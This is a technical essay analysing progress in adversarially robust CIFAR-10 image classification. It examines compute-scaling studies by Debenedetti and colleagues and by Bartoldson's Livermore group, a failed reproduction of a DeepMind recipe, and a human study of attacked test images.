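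More data also kept helping. The model that reached 70.69% in 2023 trained on 50 million synthetic images, and the one that reached 73.71% in 2024 trained on 300 million. Neither used photographs from outside CIFAR-10. Progress came in a few large steps, so a period of less than a year can easily fall between two of them.

Some of the progress in the contest's first year also didn't count under its rules. By then DeepMind was trying to train networks without outside photographs, and the best score without them rose from 64.58% to 66.10% after the contest opened. The overall record didn't change, because the older network trained with outside photographs was still half a point ahead.

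### Spending and returns

Another possibility is that developers simply spent far less on robustness than on language models. The difference in computing power was certainly large. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the training compute of Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, by allowing six FLOPs for each weight and each token, or fragment of text. With 6.7 billion weights and a trillion tokens, that gives

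6 × 6.7 × 10^9 × 10^12 ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOPs

A 400-epoch run of WideResNet-70-16, the network that held the robustness record in 2021, uses about a thousandth of that compute. Even the 2024 record run, at a little over 10^21 FLOPs, used only a few per cent of it.

Scores on language benchmarks such as MMLU also rise when developers pay to train large models for general use. Steinhardt predicted in 2022 that MMLU would improve this way, and GPT-4 set the record the following year without any training aimed at the test. Robust CIFAR-10 classifiers don't get a comparable benefit from general spending, because somebody has to pay for adversarial training specifically.

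If forecasters in 2021 underestimated future investment in language models, that would explain part of their error on MATH. Language models could have beaten the forecasts even if each dollar bought less progress than expected.

Researchers had given robustness plenty of attention, though. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a FAR AI talk, puts the number of papers on adversarial examples at about 10,000, with the problem still unsolved. The field may instead have lacked very large training runs.

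The remaining explanation is that robustness gains less from each additional unit of computation. FAR AI's agenda proposes testing this by comparing scaling laws. The gap between robustness and other abilities should widen as models grow if robustness improves more slowly with scale, may stay constant if both improve at the same rate, and should close if robustness improves faster. As a first indication, the agenda suggests comparing RobustBench scores over time with the history of clean accuracy.

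A history of that kind plots scores against dates, so it cannot be used to distinguish low returns from low spending. If robust accuracy rises by two points in a year, the cause could be a tenfold increase in compute with poor returns, or a slightly better training recipe with no increase in compute. Telling these apart requires training the same kind of model at several levels of compute and measuring the difference.

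Nobody ran such a test at anything like the scale of a language model within the contest's first year. Later work by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that the usual recipe has low returns. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take around 10^30 FLOPs. Low returns are therefore a plausible partial explanation over the long run, but a weaker one for the first year, when nobody had tried a run large enough to reach that limit.

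Progress on MATH also depended on more than computing power. Steinhardt attributed about 11 points of the gain between 2022 and 2023 to a larger model with more training data and a better balance between the two, and another 8 to training the model on step-by-step solutions it had written. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that progress on even the fastest-moving benchmark required new methods as well as scale.

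In 2023, few people were willing to give a numerical estimate of how far additional computing power would improve robustness. In the online discussion of FAR AI's agenda, one participant pointed to an early scaling study in another paper's appendix. Another asked how low the error rate might go in five to ten years, given the expected growth in compute. The reply gave details of the experiment but no estimate. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* itself judged that researchers were unlikely to solve adversarial robustness within a decade, given how little they had achieved in the previous one, though it allowed that a new algorithm could change this.

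## The 320-model study of compute and robustness

In December 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues published a controlled comparison, which a leaderboard's history cannot provide. They trained 320 robust networks on CIFAR-10 with very different amounts of compute to study how much longer computing power could drive progress. They concluded that extra compute adds very little robustness, but their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that it adds little when the supply of training images stays the same. The size of that gain is far less certain than their fitted formula implies.

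The six researchers worked at ETH Zurich, EPFL, Princeton, Georgia Tech and Livermore, none of which is a company. They also tried to repeat one of DeepMind's results, and that attempt turned out to matter as much as their formula for judging the claim that robustness takes an industrial lab's budget.

### Every combination of six choices

The team varied six things and used one model for each combination of options, for a total of 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 320.

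| Choice | Options | Effect on the cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-28-10, 34-10, 34-20 or 70-16 | Up to 7.4 times the FLOPs |
| Loss | Plain adversarial training or TRADES | TRADES adds 30% with one attack step, 8% with ten |
| Activation function | ReLU or GELU, a smoother alternative | GELU needs about 1.5 times the memory |
| Attack steps in training | 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 | Up to 5.5 times the FLOPs |
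| Schedule | 100 epochs, or 400 with weight averaging | 4 times the FLOPs, twice the memory |
| Synthetic images | None, or one million from DeepMind | Generation not counted |

The most compute-intensive combination takes about 175 times the FLOPs of the least intensive. The whole grid used more than ten thousand GPU hours, a little over 30 per model on average, but the hours were spread very unevenly. The run that took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs used over 1,500 GPU hours. Eight of the 320 combinations pair the largest network with the long schedule and ten attack steps. If each of those took as long, together they would account for more than 12,000 hours. A university group can afford a grid like this, but not several repeats of its most compute-intensive runs, and the team trained each combination only once.

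The study used weight averaging in all of the long training runs and none of the short ones, because 100 epochs are often too few for averaging to help. No comparison in the grid can therefore separate the effect of a fourfold increase in compute from that of averaging, which adds almost no computation and had improved DeepMind's results by 1.4 points. Some of the apparent benefit of more compute may come from averaging.

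The scores may also be slightly too high, because the team chose which weights to keep from each run by measuring robust accuracy on part of the test set, using a 40-step PGD attack. DeepMind used separate validation images, which avoids favouring weights that happen to suit the test images.

### Which choices mattered

Debenedetti and colleagues first checked whether they could predict a model's robust accuracy from its settings alone. They used gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They fitted 50 trees to 70% of the models and predicted AutoAttack scores for the other 30%, about 96 models, that were close to the measured values.

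The trees' predictions could save a training run for anyone choosing settings within this range. The test was fairly easy, though, because the trees were filling gaps in a grid: each held-out model differs in just one setting from eleven others, and on average about eight of those eleven were used for fitting. The trees cannot predict the effect of a larger network or a hundred times as many images, because a decision tree gives the same answer for every value beyond the largest in the data used to fit it.

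The most useful predictors were synthetic data, the loss and the number of weights. The number of attack steps was not among them, although it changes the compute needed for a run more than fivefold. The team suggests, as a hypothesis, that these three choices have driven progress in the field. That caution is sensible because a predictor's importance depends on which options are in the grid. For example, size would have had no importance if every network had been the same size.

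Adding synthetic images also made network size matter more and the choice of loss and weight averaging matter less. Without synthetic images, robust accuracy varied a lot among models of the same size, depending on those two choices. One explanation is that TRADES and weight averaging partly make up for a shortage of images by limiting overfitting, so they help less when there are more images.

Network size may have become more important only because other choices came to matter less. In DeepMind's own results, a larger network added just under three points with or without synthetic images.

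### An exponent of 0.01

To measure the return on compute, the team divided the range of FLOPs into 19 equal bins and kept only the most robust model in each. This makes sense because a bad combination of settings can waste any amount of compute, and the question was what compute can achieve when people use it well. They then fitted a power law to the 19 points:

accuracy = C × FLOPs^α

Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into a straight line with slope α. The best fit had α = 0.01 and C = 50.86. Its R² was 0.76, so the line accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the 19 best scores.

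The value of C depends on the unit of compute, which Debenedetti and colleagues do not specify. It cannot be a single operation, since a run of 10^19 FLOPs would then have a robust accuracy of about 79%, far above anything they trained. Ratios avoid the problem because C cancels out:

accuracy₂ / accuracy₁ = (FLOPs₂ / FLOPs₁)^α

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. The best of the 320 models had a robust accuracy of 60.14%, so ten times its compute would raise that to about 61.5%. The same formula can be turned round to give the compute needed for a particular score. The record at the time was about 71%, and reaching it from 60.14% would take

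(71 / 60.14)^(1/0.01) = 1.1806^100 ≈ 16 million

times the compute. Debenedetti and colleagues do not make this calculation themselves, and the result shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The exponent is rounded to two decimal places, so the fitted value could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. When an exponent is this small, the rounding makes an enormous difference.

| Exponent α | Effect of ten times the compute on accuracy | Compute needed to go from 60.14% to 71% |
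|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | × 1.012 | About 3 × 10^14 times |
| 0.010 | × 1.023 | About 16 million times |
| 0.015 | × 1.035 | About 60,000 times |

The fit is also uncertain. For a straight line through 19 points with an R² of 0.76, the usual regression formula gives a standard error of about 14% of the slope. Even if α were exactly 0.0100 before rounding, one standard error either way would put the required compute between about 2 million and 240 million times. All of these numbers are impractically large, which is the team's main point, but the formula's answers range over nine or ten orders of magnitude, which is too wide for planning a training run.

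Electricity and carbon emissions rose much faster. The team sampled the power draw of its GPUs during training, multiplied by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads, and priced the result at $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. Electricity cost and emissions both rose with FLOPs to the power of 0.95, with an R² of 0.95, so ten times the compute meant about nine times the electricity. The two results match because the team calculated emissions by multiplying electricity use by a fixed 566 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. A nearly proportional rise is unsurprising, since twice as many operations should take about twice as much electricity.

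The absolute amounts are small. If each of the four V100s in the 16-day run drew 300 watts throughout, the run would use about 730 kilowatt-hours, including the team's figure for overhead. At the team's prices, the electricity would cost under $90, and the run would emit roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At this scale, getting access to the GPUs is a much bigger obstacle than paying for the electricity.

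### The DeepMind recipe that came out 3.7 points lower

One of the 320 combinations was meant to match a published DeepMind model. It used a WideResNet-70-16 trained with TRADES for 400 epochs, with ten attack steps, weight averaging and a million synthetic images. DeepMind had reported a robust accuracy of 63.58%, but Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92%.

They had tried hard to match it, writing their own training program from the descriptions in the papers, studying the code that DeepMind had released and checking their settings repeatedly. They also followed advice from Rahul Rade, who wrote an unofficial version of DeepMind's training code. For example, they stopped the attack from updating the running averages in the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between layers. The team admits that an exact match may be possible, but found it very challenging.

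Chance cannot explain a gap this large. When Gowal and colleagues trained ten copies of a smaller network without synthetic images, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. They also trained every model twice and kept the better one, but the two scores typically differed by only about 0.12 points.

The recipes also differed slightly. DeepMind's network used the activation function Swish, while the reproduction used GELU. The two functions have similar shapes, and DeepMind had gained only 0.6 points by adopting Swish, so this difference probably explains very little of the gap. DeepMind also used a different optimiser, Adam, for the attack during training. Nobody has published a test of how much each difference contributes to the gap.

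Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that the leading methods are brittle, meaning that small changes in the training setup can spoil their results. But another group had already come close to DeepMind's score. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), a paper with funding and computing support from Tsinghua University, used the same network size, number of epochs and million synthetic images. It replaced the KL divergence in TRADES with a squared error and reached 63.35% or 63.74%, depending on the weight β given to stability under attack. With the much smaller WideResNet-28-10, the same method reached 61.51%, higher than any of the 320 models.

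That group started from Rade's code instead of writing its own. Rahul Rade (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, warns users to expect about half a point less than DeepMind's published figures for the 2020 recipe, because DeepMind never released one of the image sets it had used. This doesn't apply to the failed reproduction, since DeepMind did release its synthetic images. The reproduction most likely failed because its code got some detail wrong that Rade's code got right. The altered loss may also have helped, so comparing the two attempts doesn't fully isolate the effect of the code.

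*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* lists DeepMind's run at 800 epochs, but DeepMind reports 400. DeepMind also reports 19,000 training steps with 1,024 images each, which is about 390 passes through 50,000 images, so 400 is almost certainly correct.

The team's power law can roughly convert the accuracy gap into compute. Going from 59.92% to 63.58% multiplies accuracy by 1.061, and 1.061 to the power of 100 is about 375. By that formula, DeepMind's version of the recipe raised accuracy as much as several hundred times the compute would. Rounding in the exponent matters here too, since 0.015 gives about 50 times the compute and 0.005 gives about 140,000 times.

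Other details of training can also improve robustness as much as a large increase in compute. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained WideResNet-28-10 on five million synthetic images and changed only the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update of its weights. Robust accuracy rose from 63.90% with batches of 128 to 65.50% with batches of 2,048. According to the formula, the same gain would otherwise take about twelve times the compute. Small batches had worked best without extra images, so a group that followed the older advice would have lost more than a percentage point of robust accuracy.

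Researchers already knew about this problem. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) noted in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that most proposed improvements to adversarial training helped less than stopping training early. This led them to examine the implementation details of dozens of methods.

The failed reproduction suggests that an industrial lab's advantage can come more from unrecorded know-how than from its budget for a single run. The two groups trained networks of the same size for the same number of epochs, but one got a much better result. That know-how still depended partly on budget, because DeepMind needed its fast hardware to search for the recipe. Once someone published code for a good version of the recipe, other groups could use it without repeating the search.

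### Testing the extrapolation

Wang and colleagues' results also test the power law directly. They trained WideResNet-70-16 for 400 epochs on a million synthetic images, as in the failed reproduction, but took the images from a newer diffusion model. Robust accuracy was 65.54%, which is 5.6 points higher than in the reproduction for about the same training compute. They then trained for 2,000 epochs on 50 million images and reached 70.69%. The power law predicts that reaching that score would take about 10 million times the compute of the best of the 320 models. They reached it with about five times the training of the longest runs in the grid, and published ten months before Debenedetti and colleagues.

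Much of the improvement came from more and better images, so it doesn't contradict the claim that scaling compute is not enough. Debenedetti and colleagues had found that models trained with synthetic data gained more from compute than models without it, and they recommended further work on extra data. The improvement does show that the exponent is specific to one recipe with a fixed set of images. Every model in the grid used either no synthetic images or a million, so the amount of data did not grow with compute.

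A more generous supply of images changes the exponent. Wang and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 on 20 million synthetic images for different lengths of time.

| Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 400 | 63.69% |
| 800 | 65.66% |
| 1,200 | 66.31% |
| 1,600 | 67.14% |
| 2,000 | 67.22% |
| 2,400 | 67.31% |

Six times as much training multiplied accuracy by 1.057, an exponent of about 0.03, which is three times the value from the 320 models. Without synthetic images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, so the exponent was negative. The effect of more training can be negative, tiny or moderate, depending on the data.

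The table also shows that returns shrink as training goes on, at least for a network of this size, which a power law with a fixed exponent cannot capture. Doubling from 400 to 800 epochs corresponds to an exponent of about 0.04, and doubling from 1,200 to 2,400 to only about 0.02. The 320-model formula is too optimistic in this respect because it has no ceiling. It reaches 100% accuracy at about 10^22 times the compute of the best model and then keeps rising, which is impossible. A formula with a ceiling could fit 19 points covering two orders of magnitude about equally well and predict completely different accuracies seven orders of magnitude further out.

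The comparison with ordinary training is weaker than the study's title implies. Debenedetti and colleagues state that ordinary training gains much more from compute, but they cite earlier work for this and trained no ordinary networks themselves. Accuracy is also awkward to compare, because a model near 100% has little room to improve, so its exponent in a power law for accuracy is bound to be small. If ten times the compute raised an ordinary classifier from 90% to 95%, its errors would halve, but the exponent would be only 0.023. The gap is much clearer when measured by errors, since ten times the compute would cut the robust model's errors only from 39.9% to 38.5%, or by about a thirtieth.

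The lack of repeated runs weakens the slope estimate more than the general conclusion. Fitted robust accuracy rises by only about three points across the whole 175-fold range of compute. Random variation of a few tenths of a point per run is a noticeable share of that gain, and choosing the best run in each bin favours lucky ones. The team lists the missing confidence intervals among the study's limitations, along with the failed reproduction and the use of a single small dataset.

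The exponent may be different on another dataset. DeepMind gained 4.4 points by doubling the training on ImageNet, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.15, fifteen times the CIFAR-10 value. A single doubling is not enough to establish a scaling law, and a network that has not finished learning will always gain from more training. But ImageNet has more photographs, so extra training is less likely to be wasted. Synthetic data may also matter less there. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report that earlier attempts to use it on ImageNet brought only limited improvements.

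Later researchers have mostly cited the study for the direction of the trend it found rather than for its specific figures. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites it, along with the work of Bartoldson and colleagues, as evidence that scale alone does not fully solve the robustness problem in computer vision. The Livermore group, which shares one author with the 320-model study, pointed out that the study's formula does not account for the quality of synthetic images.

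## The Livermore scaling laws and record run

At Livermore, Bartoldson and colleagues varied the quality of the synthetic images as well as their number and the network's size. Their 2024 study produced the network at the top of RobustBench and the most detailed estimate of where more compute stops helping. They predicted a ceiling near 90% and estimated that reaching it would take 10^30 FLOPs. Both figures come from a formula that worked well up to about seven times the compute of the earlier record run. The 10^30 estimate requires extending that formula to a budget hundreds of millions of times larger than that, where a small change in the fit can change the answer by a factor of ten thousand.

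### Eight networks and seven grades of image

The team trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on images from three generators. The first was EDM, a diffusion model that refines each image in steps. The team ran it with 5, 6, 7, 10 and 20 steps to produce five levels of image quality. The other two were PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, and Discriminator Guidance (DG), which uses a second network to make a diffusion model's images more realistic. FID ranged from 35.54 for the five-step EDM images to 1.65 for the DG images.

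For four of the seven grades, the team made 100 million images and trained every network on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million of them. For the other three, it made 30 million and trained on 5, 10 and 30 million. This took 232 runs, and six more brought the total to 238. A network normally saw each image only once, but the long runs in the 320-model study went through the same million images many times, so extra training brought little new data. Livermore's computers stopped every job after 12 hours, and restarted runs reshuffled the images, so a few images came up twice. This made no notable difference in a comparison run.

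Most of the training recipe came from published work by Wang and colleagues: ten attack steps, the TRADES loss with β = 5, and weight averaging. The software record that Bartoldson (2024) filed with the US Department of Energy describes the code as an extension of theirs, free for anyone to reuse. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) paid for the work with public money from its internal research programme.

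Running AutoAttack on hundreds of networks would have taken a lot of computation, so the team used a 40-step PGD attack to fit its formulas. Scores under this attack are about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

### A term for image quality

The main formula adapts the scaling law from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of language models:

L = A/N^α + B'/D^β + E'

where B' = B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E' = E · (1 + FID)^ε

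L is the TRADES loss on the test images, N and D are again the numbers of weights and training images, and E' is the floor. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28.

The first term falls from 0.16 for the 6-million-weight network to 0.06 for the one with 316 million. Image quality affects the other two:

| FID | B' | E' |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect images) | 9.9 | 0.48 |
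| 1.65 (DG) | 7.5 | 0.56 |
| 6.79 (EDM, seven steps) | 5.6 | 0.67 |

Poorer images raise the floor and lower B'. A smaller B' shrinks the second term, which is the part of the loss that more images can remove, so each additional image helps less. The gap between good and poor images therefore widens as the dataset grows. Moving from seven-step EDM images to DG lowers the predicted loss by 0.05 with 5 million images and by 0.08 with 100 million.

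The team fitted the formula in two stages. It first used the DG runs to find the five constants that don't involve FID, then held those fixed while fitting ε and ζ to three grades of EDM images. The fitted formula also predicted the losses on PFGM++ and six-step EDM images, which the team had not used in the fit.

The researchers left out networks with fewer than 100 million weights that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because these did worse than the formula predicted. Small networks apparently reach their limit sooner than a simple sum of terms allows. The exclusion removed 12 of the 40 DG runs, leaving 28 to fit the five main constants. Restoring the excluded runs changed the constants only slightly, raising E from 0.48 to 0.49. That difference is harmless at ordinary budgets but matters a great deal in the long-range forecast.

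### Why the constant is 7,822 and not 6

To find the best network for a given budget, the team needed a formula for the compute that a run takes. Language-model researchers use

FLOPs ≈ 6 · N · D

where D counts tokens. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations for a forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much, for a total of six. For its own runs, the Livermore team measured

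FLOPs ≈ 7822 · N · D

and found it accurate to within 1% for all 233 combinations of network and dataset.

The difference comes from adversarial training and the network's architecture. Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes 27 forward passes per image instead of three, a factor of nine. A convolutional network also slides the same small filters across the image, so it uses each weight many times. In a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the early layers apply their weights at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, the middle layers at 256 and the last layers at 64. Most of the weights are in the last layers, so the average is roughly 145 uses per weight. Multiplying two operations per use by 145 uses per weight and 27 passes per image gives about 7,830.

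For a fixed budget, D is equal to FLOPs / (7822 · N), and substituting this into the loss formula leaves only N to choose. The predicted loss is lowest when

α · A/N^α = β · B'/D^β

At that point, moving a little compute from the network to the images, or the other way, would gain nothing. Solving for N gives the best network size:

N* = G · (FLOPs / 7822)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA / βB')^(1/(α+β))

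Because α and β are almost equal, the exponent is close to one half. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should use a network about ten times as large and train it on about ten times as many images. The Chinchilla researchers had reached the same conclusion for language models.

Moderate departures from the optimal network size also require little extra training compute. A network half the recommended size can reach the same predicted loss with about 10% more, and it then needs half the computation to classify each image.

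### Three fits that disagree at large budgets

Bartoldson and colleagues checked their results with two other fits. In the simpler one, an envelope fit, they took the lowest loss any network had reached at each level of compute and drew a power law through those points. This method has no floor on the loss and no term for image quality, so it needs a separate fit for each kind of image. With the five-step EDM images, the best network size grew as compute to the power of 0.73, so most of any extra compute should go to the network and little to more of these low-quality images. With PFGM++ images, the exponent was 0.56.

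A more complex formula replaced the data term with

(B/D + (Q · FID)^(κ/β))^β

where Q and κ are further constants. As D grows, B/D shrinks towards zero but the part that depends on FID stays. Imperfect images therefore act as a bottleneck, and beyond some point more of them no longer help. This version could fit all seven grades at once, whereas the main formula fitted poorly when the team included the five-step images.

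Losses are hard to interpret, so the team also fitted a straight line to convert them into robust accuracy under the PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The table compares the three fits using this line. Its first two rows are for PFGM++ images and a budget of 10^25 FLOPs, about 7,000 times the record run's.

| | Envelope | Main formula | Bottleneck formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at 10^25 FLOPs | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
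| Robust accuracy at that loss | 88% | 80% | 79% |
| Ceiling with perfect images | None | 90% | 87% |

The team describes the three sets of results as similar, and they were similar enough for its practical purpose, since all three showed that the earlier record network was too large for its budget. At 10^25 FLOPs, however, they differ by up to ten percentage points. The envelope's loss of 0.50 is also below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for the same images, so at most one of the two can be right. The envelope, like the power law from the 320-model study, never levels off.

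### A smaller network on the same budget

The earlier record of 70.69% came from a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, trained on the equivalent of 100 million images. For the same amount of compute, the main formula gives a much smaller network and over three times as many images. The team trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, which reached 71.59%, with a clean accuracy of 93.11%. It then used about seven times as much compute to train a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights on 500 million images, which set the record of 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

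The table shows why the formula favours the smaller network. Its predictions use the published, rounded constants and DG's FID, with one point subtracted because AutoAttack is stronger than the PGD attack.

| | WideResNet-70-16 (earlier record) | WideResNet-82-8 | WideResNet-94-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOPs | 2.1 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| Loss from network size | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.059 |
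| Loss from number of images | 0.109 | 0.082 | 0.075 |
| Predicted robust accuracy | 69.8% | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| Measured robust accuracy | 70.69% | 71.59% | 73.71% |

Shrinking the network raised the first source of loss by 0.021, but the extra images lowered the second by 0.027. The formula ranks all three networks correctly, though its prediction for each is about a point too low. One likely reason is that it doesn't account for the real photographs in the training data, which included one for every seven synthetic images.

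WideResNet-82-8 was a strong test of the formula because the team had excluded small networks trained on large datasets from the fit. It has 79 million weights and was trained on more than 300 million images. The formula might have failed for such a network, but WideResNet-82-8 did better than predicted.

The team trained another network on 300 million synthetic images and no real photographs, and it reached 71.7%. The generators had learned from real photographs, but once a good generator exists, a robust network evidently doesn't need to train on them directly.

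An independent experiment supports the emphasis on data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for the smaller sets so that every run used the same compute. Each doubling of the number of photographs raised robust accuracy by about five points. More compute on a fixed set also helped, but much less, and the gains soon flattened. Their measure differs from RobustBench's because they used networks that come with a mathematical guarantee against small changes, and measured the size of a change by Euclidean distance.

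Prach and Lampert also suggest why data matters so much. They removed the 512 strongest patterns of variation from the CIFAR-10 photographs, leaving only about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified what remained with about 85% accuracy. An attacker can easily wipe out such faint signals, so a robust network has to rely on stronger patterns, which make it harder to learn a rule that works on new photographs.

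### The ceiling and the 10^30 estimate

Further scaling cannot remove most of the record network's remaining loss. The formula gives a total loss of about 0.70, of which 0.56 is the floor for images of DG's quality. With those images, even an infinitely large run would reach only about 84%. Perfect images would lower the floor to 0.48, which the conversion line translates to 89.8%. This is the source of the "near 90%" ceiling.

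Robust accuracy approaches its ceiling slowly. If the network and the dataset grow in the best proportion, the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.117. Ten times the compute removes about 24% of it, and halving it takes about 370 times the compute. After the record run, the next tenfold increase in compute should add about 2.4 points of robust accuracy, and the one after that about 1.8.

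Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. They put this at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading data-centre chips of 2024. At the same speed, those chips would finish the record run in a little over two minutes, so the estimate is about 700 million times the computing used in that run. By the main formula, the best network for 10^30 FLOPs would have nearly 3 trillion weights and train on about 45 trillion images, each as good as a real photograph.

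Two of the four researchers later co-wrote *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025), which cites this result as evidence that scaling up existing adversarial training is highly inefficient and that the field needs a new approach. That conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure of 10^30, which is very uncertain.

### How sensitive the forecast is

The figure is so uncertain partly because the target lies just below the ceiling, where the curve is almost flat. The table shows how much compute different levels of robust accuracy require under the main formula, assuming perfect images.

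| Robust accuracy (PGD) | FLOPs needed | Multiple of the record run |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3 × 10^24 | About 2,000 |
| 87% | 3 × 10^26 | About 200,000 |
| 88% | 1 × 10^28 | About 8 million |
| 89% | 1 × 10^31 | About 10 billion |
| 89.5% | 1 × 10^35 | About 80 trillion |
| 90% | Out of reach | – |

The formula gives 88.7% at 10^30 FLOPs, so "human performance" in the estimate must mean slightly less than 90%. A target of 88% would take about 80 times less compute, and a target of 89.5% would take about 100,000 times more.

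Small changes in the fit have effects just as large. When the team put the 12 excluded runs back, the floor rose by only 0.01, but with the refitted constants, reaching the same 88.7% would take more than ten thousand times as much compute. The bottleneck formula has a floor of 0.52, which would make 88.7% impossible to reach with any amount of compute.

The conversion from loss to accuracy is also uncertain. The straight line fits the observed runs with an R² of 0.98, but their losses were all about 0.73 or higher by the main formula. At a loss of zero the line gives an impossible accuracy of 126%, so the true relationship has to bend somewhere. If it starts to bend before the loss falls to 0.48, the ceiling is probably lower than 89.8%.

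Language-model researchers have had similar trouble with much shorter extrapolations. Chinchilla's version of the formula needed correcting two years after publication. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of its data points from a published chart and refitted the formula to them. The floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and the exponent for data from 0.28 to 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponent to two decimals had added to the error. The original error ranges were also far too narrow. Ranges that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had fewer than 500. Livermore's published constants are also rounded and have no error ranges.

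Even a properly working fitting program may not settle the matter, because very different curves can match the same runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four sets of language-model runs using the same kind of formula and the same standard fitting method as the Livermore team. For each set, they looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, then compared the predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Livermore's largest fitted run used about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, so the 10^30 estimate extrapolates to about four billion times that compute.

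The near-term predictions are much more reliable because the record run tested the formula at nearly six times the compute of the largest fitted run. A developer can reasonably expect two or three points from the next tenfold increase in compute. The long-range forecast supports a vaguer conclusion, that getting from 74% to the high eighties with this recipe would take far more compute than anyone could plausibly devote to small photographs.

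### Images that no longer show their label

A floor in the loss could be a product of the chosen formula, so the team looked for a cause. Under attack, the record network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research group assigned each of these altered images to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the unaltered versions. They used a web page at home or in their offices over several days, with no time limit on each image. GPT-4 served as a fourth participant, classifying only the altered images.

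On average, the three people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly, while GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. The people's scores were on average 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's score fell by at least 21%. Assuming they would also have correctly classified the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

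The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants chose its original label, or if one did with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. Most of these were ambiguous, with no recognisable object of the right class. The other 39% were deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the participants gave the same wrong answer. In these cases the attack had in effect turned a picture of one thing into a picture of another while staying within the 8/255 limit.

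This happens because robust networks respond to features that people can also see. An attack can fool an ordinary network with a pattern that looks like noise, but to fool a robust one it has to add something closer to a beak or a pair of antlers. McDonald and colleagues saw a similar effect in a robust model that answers questions about pictures. The attack had to make a football visibly boxy to get the model to call it a cube. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this could make robust networks useful for fooling people.

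Removing the invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The higher network score is a fairer measure, since a network shouldn't be expected to label an image a horse when people see a dog. The higher human estimate is partly circular, because the removed images were largely ones that the team's three members had got wrong, so their average was bound to rise.

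Repairing the benchmark this way would also be awkward, because the invalid images come from attacks on one network. Attacks on another network would produce different invalid images, so people would have to repeat the check.

Similar images may also affect training. When the team ran the ordinary ten-step training attack on a test photograph of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still teach the network to call such an image a horse. Nobody knows how common these images are, but if they are common, some of the floor comes from the training method, and filtering them out might lower it.

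### Whether the two 90% figures support each other

The formula's ceiling of 89.8% is close to the human estimate of 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues present this as support for the ceiling, and LLNL says the human study corroborated it. Some connection is reasonable to expect, because no classifier should be able to reach 100% if an attack can change what an image shows, and the formula's ceiling may reflect this.

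The closeness of the two numbers is weaker evidence, and much of it may be coincidence. The bottleneck formula puts the ceiling at 87%, and AutoAttack would lower either ceiling by about another point. The human figure comes from three people in the group that ran the study, who knew CIFAR-10 well. It also includes ordinary mistakes, as the 25% drop suggests that the three mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the unaltered photographs too. Those errors account for three or four of the 9.5 points between the human estimate and 100%. The images that the team judged invalid make up only 7.3% of the test set, so if they alone caused the ceiling, it should be nearer 93%.

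The human figure also depends on which network the team attacked. The estimate adds the images that the network got right to the people's share of the rest:

0.7371 + 0.2629 × 0.637 ≈ 0.905

A network with a robust accuracy of 85% would raise the estimate to about 95% if people recognised the same share of the images it got wrong. They might recognise fewer, since attacks on a better network could fool people more often. So 90% isn't a fixed limit of human vision on this benchmark, and the attacks weren't designed to fool the participants. The study gives good evidence that the ceiling is below 100%, but very little evidence of where it is.

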